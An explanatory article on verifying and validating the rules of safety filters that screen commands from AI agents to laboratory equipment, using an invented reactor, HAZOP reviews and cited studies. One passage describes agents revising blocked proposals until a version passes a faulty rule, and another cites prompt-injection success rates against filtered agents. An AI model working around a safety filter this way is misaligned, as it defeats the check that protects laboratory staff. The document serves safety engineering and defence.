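# Validating and testing the rules of laboratory safety filters

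## What a laboratory safety filter checks and how its rules go wrong

A laboratory safety filter is software that checks each command sent to laboratory equipment against a set of rules, then lets the command run or blocks it. The sender may be a chemist, a script, or an AI agent, meaning a language model that plans a task and calls software tools to do it. Most such filters are used in self-driving laboratories, where robots and programmable instruments run experiments in a loop and software chooses each experiment based on the last results.

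Even without a safety filter, a hotplate's built-in software can refuse to heat past a limit, and careful programmers write checks into their scripts. Wattoo, Vitis and colleagues (2024), in *RABIT, a Robot Arm Bug Intervention Tool for Self-Driving Labs*, built an early filter at the University of British Columbia because they found both protections inadequate. A limit inside one device cannot prevent an accident between two devices. For example, a robot arm's own software may keep it from hitting the floor but still let it hit another arm. Checks in scripts depend on each programmer remembering them. In the university's laboratories, the glass door of a powder-dosing device had broken because a programmer forgot the command to open it. A filter gathers the checks in one place and applies them to every command, whoever sent it, so a mistake in the rules also applies to every command.

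### The path of a command

In August 2026 the AI company Anthropic opened a research preview of its Model Hardware Standard, a common format through which AI agents operate physical devices. Its basic commands read or set a value, such as a temperature. The form of such a command does not show whether it is safe. "Set the temperature to 90 °C" is equally valid for a flask of water and for a flask of ether, which boils at 35 °C and catches fire easily. *Safe-SDL* (2026), a proposed safety framework for self-driving laboratories, calls the difference between a valid command and a safe one the "Syntax-to-Safety Gap".

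Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*, describe a command's whole path in a Toronto laboratory. Their agent chose which samples to send through an instrument that separates a mixture and weighs its molecules. The agent had no direct line to the instrument. It filed a request, and the request went through several programs in turn:

- On the laboratory's server, software checked the request's arguments, the emergency stop, whether the researcher had switched the agent on, and whether the sample, the method and the number of injections stayed within limits that the researcher had approved.
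- A database service confirmed that the sample existed and opened a record for the measurement.
- A program on the instrument's own computer claimed the instrument, so that no other session could start a run at the same moment, and compared the method with a list of approved ones.
- After submission, the software polled the instrument to catch a failed launch.

When a call failed at any point, the agent received an error message with the reason and adjusted. It made 465 tool calls during the campaign, and the checks refused or deferred 12 of them. Of those 12, three were identical repeats of an earlier call, three were for a sample already in the queue, two arrived while another session held the instrument, and one would have started an injection before the researcher had enabled the agent.

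An arrangement like this protects only against commands that pass through it, so the agent must not be able to bypass it. *PUDA* (2026), another software layer for self-driving laboratories, prevents bypassing by letting the agent choose among named commands and fill in their parameters. During an experiment, the agent cannot access the low-level code that drives the devices.

To reach a verdict, the filter needs the command, the rules and the laboratory state, which is its record of temperatures, contents, positions and device settings. In *LabGuard*, Yang, Ji and colleagues (2026) built a filter for simulated laboratory robots and expressed this, in slightly simplified form, as *v* = *E*(*ρ*, *s*, *a*), where *ρ* is the rule in executable form, *s* the live state, *a* the proposed action and *v* the verdict. Their filter can return "pass", "modify" or "block".

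Some rules can be checked without knowing the state of the laboratory. *EAA* (Du, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a system of agents for X-ray microscopy at Argonne National Laboratory, places range checks inside the functions that move the motors, so a position outside the range raises an error whatever else is happening in the room. Other rules depend on the current state. In *LabEvolver* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a robot arm mixes solutions to a target acidity, and the filter stops it from picking up the pH meter while it still holds a test tube. Rules can also depend on recent events. *Experiment-as-Code Labs* (2026) describes a handoff between a device and a person, or between two devices, that can cause harm even though the code is correct, unless the software enforces a cooling period first.

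The filter's record of the state goes out of date as soon as anything moves, so the filter has to refresh it. Wang and colleagues update the beaker's mass and pH from a balance and a pH meter as the work proceeds. Wattoo and colleagues' tool predicts the resulting state before each command. It then runs the command, queries the devices, and halts with a malfunction alert if their reported state differs from the prediction.

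### A reactor with four rules

The following reactor is an invention for the sake of illustration, and its numbers are not operating advice for any real equipment.

A small laboratory owns a 1-litre glass reactor with a stirrer. A thermostat heats or cools the reactor's contents by pumping fluid through a jacket around the vessel. A dosing pump adds a liquid reagent from a bottle. An AI agent runs the experiments by sending three kinds of command: set the jacket temperature, set the stirrer speed, and dose a given volume at a given rate. The filter enforces four rules.

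| Rule | Command it applies to | State the filter needs |
|---|---|---|
| Jacket set point at most 80 °C | Set the jacket temperature | None |
| Dosing rate at most 5 mL/min | Start dosing | None |
| Start dosing only if the stirrer runs at 200 revolutions per minute (rpm) or more | Start dosing | Stirrer speed |
| Total volume at most 800 mL | Start dosing | Volume already in the vessel |

The filter lets a command run if it breaks none of the four rules. The rule set consists of the rules, their thresholds and this default verdict. Limits like these are common. For example, *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (2026) lists container volumes, maximum agitation speeds and chemical compatibility among the conditions its software checks in simulation before a run.

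Suppose the vessel holds 600 mL, the stirrer turns at 250 rpm, and the agent asks for 150 mL at 4 mL/min. The rate is under 5 mL/min, the stirrer speed is over 200 rpm, and the new total of 750 mL is within the 800 mL limit. The filter passes the command and the pump runs for a little over 37 minutes. If the agent then asks for another 100 mL, the total would be 850 mL, so the filter blocks the command and returns the reason. The agent can ask for 50 mL instead.

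### Six ways for the rules to fail

A faulty rule set can cause missed hazards, where the filter lets through a dangerous command or situation, or false rejections, where it blocks a safe command. The faults behind these two kinds of error differ considerably, as do the methods for finding them.

A rule may be missing. Liu and colleagues describe their own checks as "operational rather than chemical" because they control which requests reach the instrument and do not assess whether an experiment is hazardous. This mattered little in Toronto, where people mixed the reactions by hand and the agent only chose measurements. It would matter more if the agent also did the mixing. In simulation, Yang and colleagues replayed 70 unsafe scenarios against rules that people had translated correctly, and the filter caught 54. It missed the other 16 because it had no suitable type of check, such as one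 that tracks a heat-releasing reaction, so rewording the existing rules would not have caught any of them.

A rule may exist but contain the wrong number. When a researcher in British Columbia set up the filter there, entering the device descriptions and one custom rule took about three hours, and debugging the entries took about four more. One of the errors was a minus sign in a location where a plus belonged. Mismatched units can cause the same problem and are harder to notice. Suppose a dosing rule sets a limit of 5, meaning 5 mL/min, but the reactor's pump counts in millilitres per second. If the agent sends a rate of 1, the filter passes the command because 1 is less than 5. The pump then delivers 60 mL/min, twelve times the intended limit, while every log entry looks normal.

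Mistranslation is harder to spot because the rule has the right number but the wrong condition. It can happen when a person or a language model turns an intention that someone else stated in ordinary language into code. For example, if a programmer compares each dose with the reactor's 800 mL limit but forgets to add the volume already in the vessel, the rule will allow a 300 mL dose into a vessel that already contains 600 mL. Wattoo and colleagues found a real case in their collision-prevention tool. It raised an alarm when an empty robot arm moved toward the platform, but when the arm held a vial, the vial hit the platform before any alarm because the check used only the arm's dimensions. They then corrected the check.

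Language models make it easy to translate rules into conditions, but the translations are not reliable. The best version of Yang and colleagues' translator, tested on rules from sources it had not trained on, reproduced the exact condition that human annotators had written in only 23.1% of cases. Some of the mismatches may be harmless, since the same condition can be written in different ways, such as "temp > 80" and "80 < temp". Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their looser, word-by-word score can miss this. Even so, the figure is too low to justify installing such translations without reading them first.

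Two rules can each be sensible and still conflict. Wattoo and colleagues derived some rules from three months of recorded commands and others from conversations with the researchers. Where the two sources disagreed, they kept the researchers' version, which resolved those conflicts before the filter ran. Conflicts that appear only in certain states are worse. Suppose the reactor's owners add a fifth rule to reduce splashing, which limits the stirrer to 150 rpm while the vessel contains less than 300 mL. Dosing requires 200 rpm, so no dose can start with 250 mL in the vessel. Until someone adds liquid by hand, the filter will falsely reject every dose, however the agent changes its plan. Staff may be tempted to temporarily suspend one of the rules as an override, but they could suspend the wrong one, especially late at night.

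A correct rule can still give a wrong verdict when the recorded laboratory state is wrong. Suppose the reactor's filter calculates the volume by adding up the doses it has passed, and a colleague pours in 200 mL of solvent by hand. The record now shows 500 mL, but the vessel holds 700 mL. The filter passes a dose of 250 mL, which brings the 1-litre vessel to 950 mL. In British Columbia, a collaborator who was asked to plant bugs in a script deleted the command that makes the arm pick up a vial. The rest of the experiment ran without the vial, and the filter raised no alarm because the gripper had no pressure sensor and there was no camera on it. Another bug told an arm to move to a position it could not reach, and the arm skipped the move without reporting an error. Faulty sensors have the same effect as missing ones, and *Safe-SDL* lists them among the risks that spread from one part of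 a laboratory to the next.

A rule that was right when written can become wrong when the laboratory changes. If the reactor's vessel cracks and a technician fits a 500 mL replacement, the 800 mL rule will still allow doses that overflow it. Wattoo and colleagues remark that self-driving laboratories are always in a prototyping phase, so such changes are routine. One of their rules allows a container into the centrifuge only if a red dot on the machine faces north. If someone moves the robot to the other side of the bench, north may be the wrong direction. People also change the limits, sometimes without a review. In the Toronto campaign, a researcher had the injection limit raised outside the approval step.

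### When people come to rely on the filter

These faults matter mainly because a filter is meant to let the chemist leave instead of watching every step. In the Toronto campaign, one approval replaced a sign-off for each measurement. The longest stretch without a message from the researcher lasted 8 hours 27 minutes, during which the agent submitted 13 samples and analysed 16 results. *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7* (Sisson, 2026) reports that the A-Lab at the University of California, Berkeley, runs its furnaces and centrifuges past midnight with nobody in the room. If a rack jams or a sample spills, the work halts and a sleeping graduate student gets an alert. A filter can also alert someone when it blocks a command, rightly or wrongly, but it sends no alert when it passes a dangerous one.

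Other safeguards also tend to weaken. During the trials in British Columbia, the limits inside the devices and the checks inside the scripts stayed on and worked alongside the filter. A laboratory that trusts its filter has less reason to keep writing those checks. It also loses what *Safe-SDL* describes as the situational awareness of trained staff, such as a chemist who recognises the early signs of a runaway reaction and acts without needing a rule. If staff had been covering for a missing rule without noticing, the hazard is missed once the laboratory runs unattended.

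Agents rely on the filter to correct their proposals. In Liu and colleagues' system, the agent's instructions describe a refusal as information it can use to correct itself. In Wang and colleagues' system, each refusal produces a log that the agent uses to plan again, and in one run with a weaker language model the filter stopped 15 proposals before the solution reached its target. This works well when the rules are right, but when a rule is wrong the agent keeps revising until it finds a version that passes, which may be the dangerous one. Wang and colleagues' agent also stores its diagnoses of blocked actions for use in later experiments, so a false rejection could keep shaping its plans after someone has corrected the rule.

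False rejections do the most harm when they lead people to ignore or abandon safety checks. Wattoo and colleagues warn of alarm fatigue, in which researchers start to ignore alarms that go off too often for no reason. Their own tool raised no false alarms in testing, but they visited a second self-driving laboratory at the same university where the staff had stopped using safety sensors because of malfunctions and the prospect of frequent false alarms. The staff said they needed some other protection.

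## What it means for a rule set to be correct and complete

Before a laboratory leaves its reactor running overnight with a safety filter enforcing four rules, someone should check each rule in two ways. Verification checks that the code matches the written rule. Validation checks that the rule, when enforced exactly, prevents the harm it is meant to prevent.

The reactor's stirrer rule can pass verification but fail validation. It allows dosing to start only if the stirrer runs at 200 rpm or more, to stop reagent from collecting unmixed in the vessel, where it could all react at once when stirring resumes. Even if the code gives the right verdict at every speed from 0 to 400 rpm, the agent could start the 37-minute dose from the earlier example and, five minutes later, send a command to set the stirrer to 0. None of the four rules applies to stirrer commands, so the filter would allow this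 one. The pump would then add reagent to an unstirred vessel for another half hour, and the reagent would collect unmixed.

Zizyte, Hutchison and colleagues (2021), in *The Importance of Safety Invariants in Robustness Testing Autonomy Systems*, found a similar error in ArduPilot, an open-source drone platform. The speed along each axis stayed within the limit, but the drone's overall speed exceeded it. A drone moving at 4 m/s north and 4 m/s east, for example, is flying at 5.7 m/s. Their team at Carnegie Mellon University has tested more than 25 autonomous systems, and most of the designs included no testable safety specification. Validation needs one to compare the rules with. For the stirrer, the specification could be "no reagent enters the vessel while the stirrer turns slower than 200 rpm". This is a safety invariant, a condition that must always hold to avoid a given harm. Unlike the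 rule, which covers only the start of the dose, it applies throughout.

A filter can be proved to apply its formal rules correctly even when those rules leave out part of the policy they came from. Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, built a filter for AI agents that do customer-service work. They wrote its rules in Lean, a language in which a computer checks mathematical proofs, and proved that the filter's verdict matches the formal meaning of the rules for every possible history of calls. In simulated retail, airline and telecom work, agents without the filter made at least 33 calls that the rules forbid, and agents with it made none. But the formal rules covered only part of the original English policy. When a language model compared the agents' actions with that policy, it flagged 9.7% of the test conversations without the filter and 6.5% with it. Some of those flags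 were the model's mistakes. Others came from requirements that nobody had turned into formal rules, or from wrong records of what the customer had agreed to. Proofs about the code could not have revealed either problem.

According to Leveson's *Completeness in Formal Specification Language Design for Process-Control Systems* (2000), accidents involving computers in process control usually result from incomplete or otherwise flawed requirements, not coding errors.

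### Four meanings of "complete"

People use "complete" for at least four different properties, and a rule set can have some of them without the others.

| Meaning | Example on the reactor | What can establish it |
|---|---|---|
| Every command gets a verdict in every state | A dose request gets a verdict even when the stirrer reading is missing | Proof |
| Every known hazard has a rule | Overflow, overheating and poor mixing each have one | Checking a finite list, plus validation of each rule |
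| Every real hazard has a rule | This includes hazards that nobody has thought of | Evidence only |
| The rule language can express the hazard | "Stirred without a break for ten minutes" needs a record of past speeds | Writing the rule, or proving that no rule could work |

The easiest requirement to meet is that the filter gives a verdict for everything. *Software requirements analysis for real-time process-control systems* (Jaffe, Leveson and colleagues, 1991) sets out criteria for finding errors in specifications, and its robustness criteria require a defined behaviour in every state and for every input. Leveson explains that the conditions for leaving each state must together cover all possibilities, and that the specification must also cover the case where no input arrives for a given time. A filter with a default verdict meets most of these criteria automatically. Leveson cautions that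 a specification that meets them can still omit assumptions about the system's surroundings.

To check that every known hazard has a rule, a reviewer looks for a matching rule for each entry in the hazard list. Leveson's method supports this check by linking each requirement to the hazard analysis and to the code in both directions. The links show only that a rule exists. If a technician fitted a 500 mL vessel, "overflow" would still be linked to the 800 mL rule, although that rule would no longer prevent an overflow.

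No one can prove that every real hazard has a rule, because there is no list of all real hazards to compare with the rules. Leveson calls absolute completeness "probably unattainable" and says that the only complete specification of a thing would be the thing itself. She aims instead for sufficient completeness, meaning that the specification separates wanted from unwanted behaviour in the respects that the designers and customers care about. Hazard reviews, past accidents and planted faults can add evidence that nothing important is missing, but they cannot prove it.

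An incomplete list can also be worse than no list. Leveson cites experiments in which people given an incomplete description of a problem did worse than people given none, because they took it to be the whole problem. In one, Fischhoff left branches out of fault trees, which are diagrams of how a system can fail, and both experts and novices overlooked the missing branches. Staff who see four rules on a screen could likewise assume the list is complete.

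The rule language can also limit what a rule set can express. Leveson's language requires an "unknown" value for every variable that describes the process, and it marks an input as obsolete after a set time. She added these features because many accidents happened when software assumed that nothing had changed while the computer was idle. A language that requires a number for the reactor's stirrer speed cannot express that nobody knows whether the stirrer is turning. Sankar and colleagues' language can refer to the past, such as a condition that has held since an earlier event, so it could express ten minutes of unbroken stirring.

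Sometimes it is possible to prove that no rule will work. If a safe situation and a dangerous one involve the same command and leave identical records in the filter, every rule will either allow both or block both. The 200 mL of solvent that a colleague pours in by hand creates this problem, and only a new sensor or a manual entry can solve it. Yang and colleagues' filter missed some scenarios because it lacked a suitable type of check, a milder problem that extending the rule language could fix.

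### Tabulating the conditions

Some checks need only the rules and a list of the commands, with no model of the chemistry. An early version was written for ONCOCIN, an expert system (a program that applies specialists' rules) that advised doctors at Stanford on patients in trials of cancer treatments. Suwa, Scott and Shortliffe (1982), in *An Approach to Verifying Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based Expert System*, describe a program that collects the rules for one decision, finds the conditions they use, and lists every combination of those conditions.

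In a worked example by Suwa and colleagues, seven rules set the dose of one drug based on three conditions: whether the blood counts called for a lower dose, whether this was the first cycle of chemotherapy, and whether it was the first cycle after significant radiation. Of the eight possible combinations, one had two rules that gave different doses, another had two rules that gave the same dose, and two had no rule that gave a dose. Their program then drafted a missing rule, filling in the conditions and leaving the dose blank for the specialist. They presented this as an addition to testing on sample cases, since even hundreds of test runs can rarely guarantee that a set of rules has no errors left.

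The same exercise for the reactor takes a few minutes by hand. The table stays finite even with numeric readings because only the thresholds matter, so all speeds of 200 rpm or more count as one case. The dosing rules use three yes-or-no conditions, which again give eight combinations. One passes and seven fail, so the rules cover all eight. Gaps appear when the table also includes the other two commands, missing readings, and unusual values.

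| Command | Situation | What the four rules do | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start dosing | All three dosing conditions met | All satisfied | Pass |
| Start dosing | At least one condition not met | At least one broken | Block |
| Start dosing | Stirrer reading missing | Stirrer rule has no defined result | Undefined |
| Start dosing | Volume of −200 mL | All satisfied | Pass |
| Set the jacket temperature | −40 °C | Satisfied, as there is no lower limit | Pass |
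| Set the stirrer speed | Any speed, in any state | None applies | Pass by default |

The rows for missing and odd values come from *Checklist for Safety Critical Systems*, a plain-English version of Jaffe and colleagues' criteria. Its opening questions are whether the specification gives a response to out-of-range values for every input and to an expected input that never arrives. Zizyte and colleagues found that several systems failed on odd values, letting negative or non-numeric speeds past the limits. They suspect that the developers had written the check too simply.

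A negative dose could cause the reactor to overflow. Suppose the vessel holds 750 mL and the agent mistakenly requests a dose of −200 mL. The filter allows the request and lowers its recorded volume to 550 mL, but the pump does nothing. A dose of 250 mL then brings the recorded volume to exactly 800 mL, which the rule allows, but fills the 1-litre vessel to the brim.

Tabulating also exposes rules that have no effect. If an old limit of 10 mL/min remains alongside the limit of 5 mL/min, it never blocks anything that the lower limit would allow. Suwa and colleagues point out that such duplication may be harmless until someone changes or deletes only one of the two rules. If the laboratory deletes the 5 mL/min rule by accident, every dosing command still appears to have a rate limit, but rates between 5 and 10 mL/min are no longer blocked.

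A person still has to check the table. Suwa and colleagues' program treats every combination as needing a rule, but some combinations make no sense. For example, the −40 °C row does not matter if the reactor's thermostat cannot cool below 5 °C. Of the inconsistencies the program reports, only a conflict is certain to be an error.

### Larger rule sets

Each new yes-or-no condition doubles the number of combinations to check, so 20 conditions give over a million. A constraint solver handles this by treating the rules as formulas and searching for values that satisfy them all. AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* describes such a tool for Cedar, Amazon's open-source language for rules about who may access what. It finds rules that are redundant because another rule already permits the same requests, rules whose conditions can never hold, permissions that a prohibition cancels entirely, and types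 of action that the rules always deny. Its answers cover every possible request, and when it reports that a property fails, at least one real request breaks it. It can also compare two versions of a rule set.

The splash rule from the earlier example caps the stirrer at 150 rpm while the vessel holds less than 300 mL. A solver would look for a volume *V* and a speed *n* with *V* < 300, *n* ≤ 150 and *n* ≥ 200. It would find none, which proves that no dose can start below 300 mL while the cap holds.

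In *VEPA*, Nguyen, Miculicich and colleagues (2026) define a rule as a condition with a decision, either "allow" or "refuse". A rule's scope is the set of events that meet its condition. Two rules conflict if their decisions differ and their scopes share at least one event. Such an event, called a witness, gives the reviewer a concrete case to consider. When no rule applies, their formal policy abstains, so a default decision does not hide the uncovered case. They add that a rule free of conflicts may still do badly on new cases, so in their system a new rule affects decisions only after enough evidence supports it.

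Many faults can be found without a solver. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) used a language model to turn written company policies into rules for AI agents, then compared each draft with the list of available commands and their parameters. These comparisons led to the repair or rejection of 29 of 79 drafts for an airline and 7 of 53 for a shop. One draft blocked every action until the customer had logged in, including the two lookups that perform the login. A rule for the reactor would have the same problem if it blocked every command, including the one that reads the stirrer speed, until the filter had read that speed.

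These comparisons examine one rule at a time, so they miss pairs of rules that each block the command the other depends on. They also miss rules whose meaning is reversed. In Yu and colleagues' telecom policy, agents had to check that a bill was overdue before sending a payment request, but the resulting rule blocked payment requests when a bill was overdue. The rule named a real command and a real condition, so the error appeared only when the rule was tested against recorded conversations, where it would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests in successful runs.

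### A rinse, an emergency stop and a filter that blocks everything

Suppose an update to the reactor's software adds a "rinse" command, which pumps in 250 mL of solvent from a separate line, and no rule mentions it. A default-allow filter, which passes whatever no rule blocks, would let a rinse fill the vessel to the brim if it already held 750 mL. A default-deny filter, which blocks whatever no rule permits, would prevent this but would also block a harmless rinse of an empty vessel until someone wrote a rule permitting it. Both filters either allow or block every command, so proving that property would not distinguish them.

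Cedar denies by default, and a single prohibition overrides any number of permissions. The named commands in *PUDA* come close to default-deny for laboratories, because people have reviewed the device functions behind them and the software checks that each command exists. Default-deny seems the better choice for an unattended laboratory, since a false rejection usually wastes some time and a missed hazard may destroy the reactor. But it protects only against commands that nobody has permitted. If someone adds a rule that permits "rinse" and forgets the volume limit, the vessel can overflow just as it would under default-allow.

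A similar choice arises when a reading is missing. The prohibition "block dosing if the stirrer is stopped" and the requirement "allow dosing only if the stirrer is running" give different results when the stirrer's sensor is offline. The filter cannot confirm whether the stirrer is stopped or running, so the prohibition lets the dose through and the requirement blocks it. Yu and colleagues prefer requirements for this reason, at least where a policy asks for confirmation or authorization. The filter by Sankar and colleagues goes further and refuses any call for which it cannot evaluate a relevant rule.

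Suppose the laboratory adds two sensible-sounding rules to the reactor: "stop everything when the contents are hotter than 90 °C" and "never stop the stirrer while unreacted reagent is present". At 95 °C, with reagent in the vessel, the first rule requires the stirrer to stop and the second forbids it. A solver would find this conflict, and letting prohibitions take precedence, as Cedar does, would resolve it by keeping the stirrer running. That happens to be the right result here, because without stirring the contents lose heat to the jacket more slowly and the reagent can separate and build up. Giving emergency rules precedence would also make the filter consistent, but it would be much more dangerous. It would be better to correct the first rule. Its purpose was to stop adding heat and reagent, so it should stop only the dosing and the heating.

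A filter that blocks every command has no missed commands or conflicts and gives a verdict in every case, but it is useless. Any claim about safety therefore needs a second measure, permissiveness, which is how much safe and useful work the rules allow. In a separate test, Sankar and colleagues set their filter to let the agent read data but not change it. Attacks that gave the agent malicious instructions directly succeeded 5.9% of the time, down from 57.9%, and attacks that hid instructions in the data it read fell from 22.3% to 3.8%. But success on legitimate tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%. In telecom, where legitimate tasks rarely needed to change anything, task success stayed at about 75%. Yu and colleagues saw a similar drop when they repaired one rule for a simulated messaging system. Attacks that ran fell from 15 of 105 to none, but success on legitimate tasks fell from 57.1%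 to 14.3%.

*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, describes a "minimally restrictive" filter that intervenes only at the edge of the safe region. Few laboratories can define that edge exactly, but they can list commands the filter must allow and commands it must block. For the reactor, the allowed commands could include adding 150 mL at 4 mL/min to 600 mL with the stirrer at 250 rpm.

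### From verified rules to a safe laboratory

"All the rules are verified, so the laboratory is safe" is a tempting inference, especially when the verification is a mathematical proof. Sankar and colleagues do not make it. They state that their guarantee depends on the rules that people reviewed, on faithful reports of the surroundings, and on every call with consequences going through the filter. For a laboratory, the inference needs at least six premises:

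1. **The code matches each written rule.** Verification establishes this premise and no other.
2. **Each rule prevents the harm it is meant to prevent.** The stirrer rule does not, because it applies only when a dose starts.
3. **Every real hazard has a rule.** If someone refills the dosing bottle with a different reagent that reacts violently with the contents, the four rules pass the dose as before.
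4. **The recorded state is right when the command runs.** Suppose the filter adds each dose to its record only after the pump finishes. The agent requests 150 mL into 600 mL and, while the pump is running, requests another 150 mL. The filter calculates 750 mL both times and the vessel ends up with 900 mL. Sankar and colleagues' filter avoids this error by recording each approved call before it runs. *Experiment-as-Code Labs* gives expired calibration as another way for a correct workflow to become unsafe.
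5. **Every command goes through the filter.** A colleague who starts the pump from its front panel bypasses all four rules.
6. **Blocking commands is enough to prevent harm.** A reaction that is already running away needs no further command to boil over. To stop it, something must cool the vessel, and a filter that can only refuse commands cannot do that. A default-deny filter with no rule that permits emergency cooling would even block an agent that tried.

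## Using hazard reviews to find missing rules

Tabulating the reactor's rules exposed several gaps, but only among the commands and readings already in the table. To find hazards that nobody has listed, people who know the equipment and the chemistry have to ask how each part of the process could go wrong. The chemical industry's usual method is the hazard and operability study, or HAZOP. A team applies guide words such as "more", "less" and "late" to one part of the process at a time, which helps them consider deviations they would otherwise miss.

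HAZOP came from Imperial Chemical Industries, a British company. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE, 2025) dates it to 1963, when a team of three met regularly for several months to analyse the design of a new phenol plant. They called the work "operability studies". According to Mocellin, De Tommaso and colleagues, in *Experimental methods in chemical engineering*, HAZOP became standard after an explosion at a chemical plant in Flixborough, England, killed 28 people in 1974.

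### From guide word to action

Before the first meeting, the team collects the drawings, equipment specifications and operating procedures. It then works through the process in a fixed order:

1. The team chooses a node, which is a part small enough to have one clear purpose, such as a pipe, a vessel or a single step in a procedure.
2. Someone states what the node should do. For the reactor's dosing step, this could be "add 150 mL of reagent at 4 mL/min to 600 mL of stirred solvent at 65 °C".
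3. The team combines a guide word with a parameter, such as flow, temperature or stirring. "More" and "flow" give "reagent arrives too fast".
4. For each deviation, the team looks for realistic causes in the equipment, the software, the staff and the surroundings.
5. The team writes down the consequence, the existing safeguards and any action to take, then moves to the next guide word.

The guide word "no" means that nothing of the intended kind happens, and "reverse" means that the opposite happens. "Other than" covers substitutions, such as the wrong liquid in a bottle, while "early" and "late" concern time. The team skips combinations that mean nothing, such as "reverse temperature". The nodes in laboratory work are mostly steps, because the same vessel serves several purposes in turn. *An automated system for batch hazard and operability studies* explains that hazards in such batch processes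 arise from departures from the procedure as well as from wrong temperatures or flows.

Mocellin and colleagues assess the consequence without counting the protection that the design already includes. This matters when the protection is a safety filter, because a team that writes "the filter blocks it" as the consequence of a fast dose will not ask what happens if the rule has the wrong unit. If the team writes "the contents boil over", it has to decide whether the rule is good enough.

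The team always needs someone who designed the system and someone who uses it, under an experienced leader. For the reactor, that could mean the chemist who devised the reaction, the technician who maintains the pump, and the person who wrote the rules. It would be sensible for somebody else to lead, since the rule writer will tend to defend the rules. Mocellin and colleagues also warn against redesigning the equipment during the meeting, and they want each action to name a definite task, such as "install a non-return valve" rather than "consider backflow".

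### The reactor's dosing step

The table below applies seven guide words to the dosing step. It covers both the commands and the filter's records.

| Deviation | Cause | Consequence | Existing safeguard | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No stirring after dosing has begun | The agent sets the speed to 0, or the motor stalls | Reagent collects unmixed and reacts at once when stirring resumes | Stirrer rule, at the start only | Add a rule for stirrer commands; install a pump cut-out |
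| More reagent per minute | The agent requests too high a rate, or the pump uses another unit | The reaction heats the contents faster than the jacket cools them | Rate rule | Measure what the pump delivers in one minute |
| Less temperature | The agent doses before the contents are warm, or cools them during the dose | Reagent builds up and later reacts all at once | None | Add a temperature rule; connect the cut-out to the temperature probe |
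| Less volume on record than in the vessel | A colleague pours in solvent by hand | The vessel overflows | Volume rule, working from a wrong record | Have staff enter every addition; put a tray under the vessel |
| Reverse flow | The pump stops and liquid siphons back | The contents react in the reagent bottle | None | Install a non-return valve |
| Other than the intended reagent | Someone refills the bottle with the wrong liquid | An unknown reaction | Label on the bottle | Have a second person check each refill |
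| Early end to stirring | The agent stops the stirrer as soon as the pump stops | The last of the reagent settles before it has reacted | None | Keep the new stirrer rule in force after the dose |
| Late stirrer reading | The connection to the sensor hangs | The filter passes a dose on the basis of an old speed | None | Wire the cut-out directly to the sensor |

A lower temperature ("less temperature" in the review) can create a hazard that none of the four rules covers, and it is easy to overlook because cold usually seems safe. At 65 °C the reagent reacts almost as soon as it enters the vessel. If each millilitre releases 0.8 kJ, a flow of 4 mL/min produces 3.2 kJ per minute, or about 53 watts, which the jacket removes easily. If the pump stops, the heat soon stops too.

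At 20 °C the reagent reacts slowly. Suppose only a quarter of the 150 mL reacts during the dose, leaving 112.5 mL that can still release 90 kJ. The agent sees that the reaction is incomplete and sets the jacket to 80 °C to finish it. As the contents warm, the reaction speeds up and releases heat faster, which speeds it up further. If the 750 mL of contents need 1.5 kJ to warm by 1 °C, then 90 kJ warms them by 60 °C. If the reaction runs away at 50 °C with nearly all of that reagent left, the contents would heat towards 110 °C, and a solvent that boils at 100 °C would boil over. The jacket would keep adding heat until the contents were hotter than 80 °C. Every command would have passed the four rules, because the rate was 4 mL/min, the stirrer turned at 250 rpm, the volume was 750 mL, and the jacket was at its limit but not above it.

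The deviation "no stirring after dosing has begun" reveals the known weakness in the stirrer rule. A HAZOP also involves identifying every realistic cause, and the two causes here need different remedies. A rule can block the agent's command to stop the stirrer, but if the motor stalls, there is no command for the filter to block.

### Two new rules and a matrix

The review leads the laboratory to add two rules, again with invented numbers:

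- The temperature rule allows a dose to start only if the contents are at 60 °C or hotter.
- The keep-stirring rule blocks any command to set the stirrer below 200 rpm while a dose is running and for 30 minutes afterwards.

The laboratory also fits a pump cut-out, a relay that works without the filter. It cuts power to the pump if the stirrer falls below 200 rpm or the contents leave the range from 60 to 85 °C. This protects against the stalled motor and against contents that cool halfway through a dose. A rule that blocked cold jacket settings during a dose would be a poor substitute, because the agent may need to cool the contents quickly if they get too hot. The cut-out stops the reagent but lets the agent change the jacket temperature. The temperature rule is still useful, because with it the filter refuses the dose and returns a reason. With the cut-out alone, the pump would stay off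 but the filter would record 150 mL as added.

The temperature rule applies to only one reaction. When a reagent reacts instantly at 10 °C, chemists often add it to a cold vessel on purpose, and for it the 60 °C limit would cause only false rejections.

The team can now link each hazard to whatever deals with it. Several deviations lead to the same harm, so the eight rows of the HAZOP table give only six hazards. The team found a seventh when it looked for causes outside the laboratory.

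| Hazard | Rule | Other safeguard | Accepted risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat builds up faster than the jacket removes it | Rate rule, jacket rule | Cut-out at 85 °C | None |
| Unreacted reagent builds up in cold contents | Temperature rule | Cut-out below 60 °C | None |
| Reagent collects unmixed | Stirrer rule, keep-stirring rule | Cut-out below 200 rpm | The blade works loose while the motor turns |
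| The vessel overflows | Volume rule | Log of additions by hand; tray | Someone forgets the log and the tray catches the spill |
| Contents flow back into the reagent bottle | None | Non-return valve | None |
| The reagent bottle holds the wrong liquid | None | Second person checks each refill | Both people misread the label |
| A power cut interrupts a dose | None | None | Pump and stirrer stop together, with little unreacted reagent present |

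If the last three columns of a row were all empty, nobody would have dealt with that hazard. A rule that appears in no row of the matrix either protects against nothing or protects against a hazard the team forgot to list, so someone should find out why the laboratory has it.

Reviewers need to record the reason for accepting each risk. The laboratory can accept the risk of a power cut only because the temperature rule keeps the amount of unreacted reagent small. If someone later removes that rule to allow cold dosing, a power cut could leave more than 100 mL of unreacted reagent in an unstirred vessel.

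### Guide words for messages and conditions

HAZOP's usual parameters describe liquids in pipes. A filter handles messages and conditions, so the guide words need a different interpretation. Guiochet (2016), in *Hazard analysis of human-robot interactions with HAZOP-UML*, provides one for robots that work close to people. The method uses three kinds of diagram from the Unified Modeling Language (UML), a standard set for describing software. Use cases list the conditions that must hold before, during and after a task. Sequence diagrams show the messages that pass between a person and the robot, and state machines show the robot's operating modes and what moves it from one to another.

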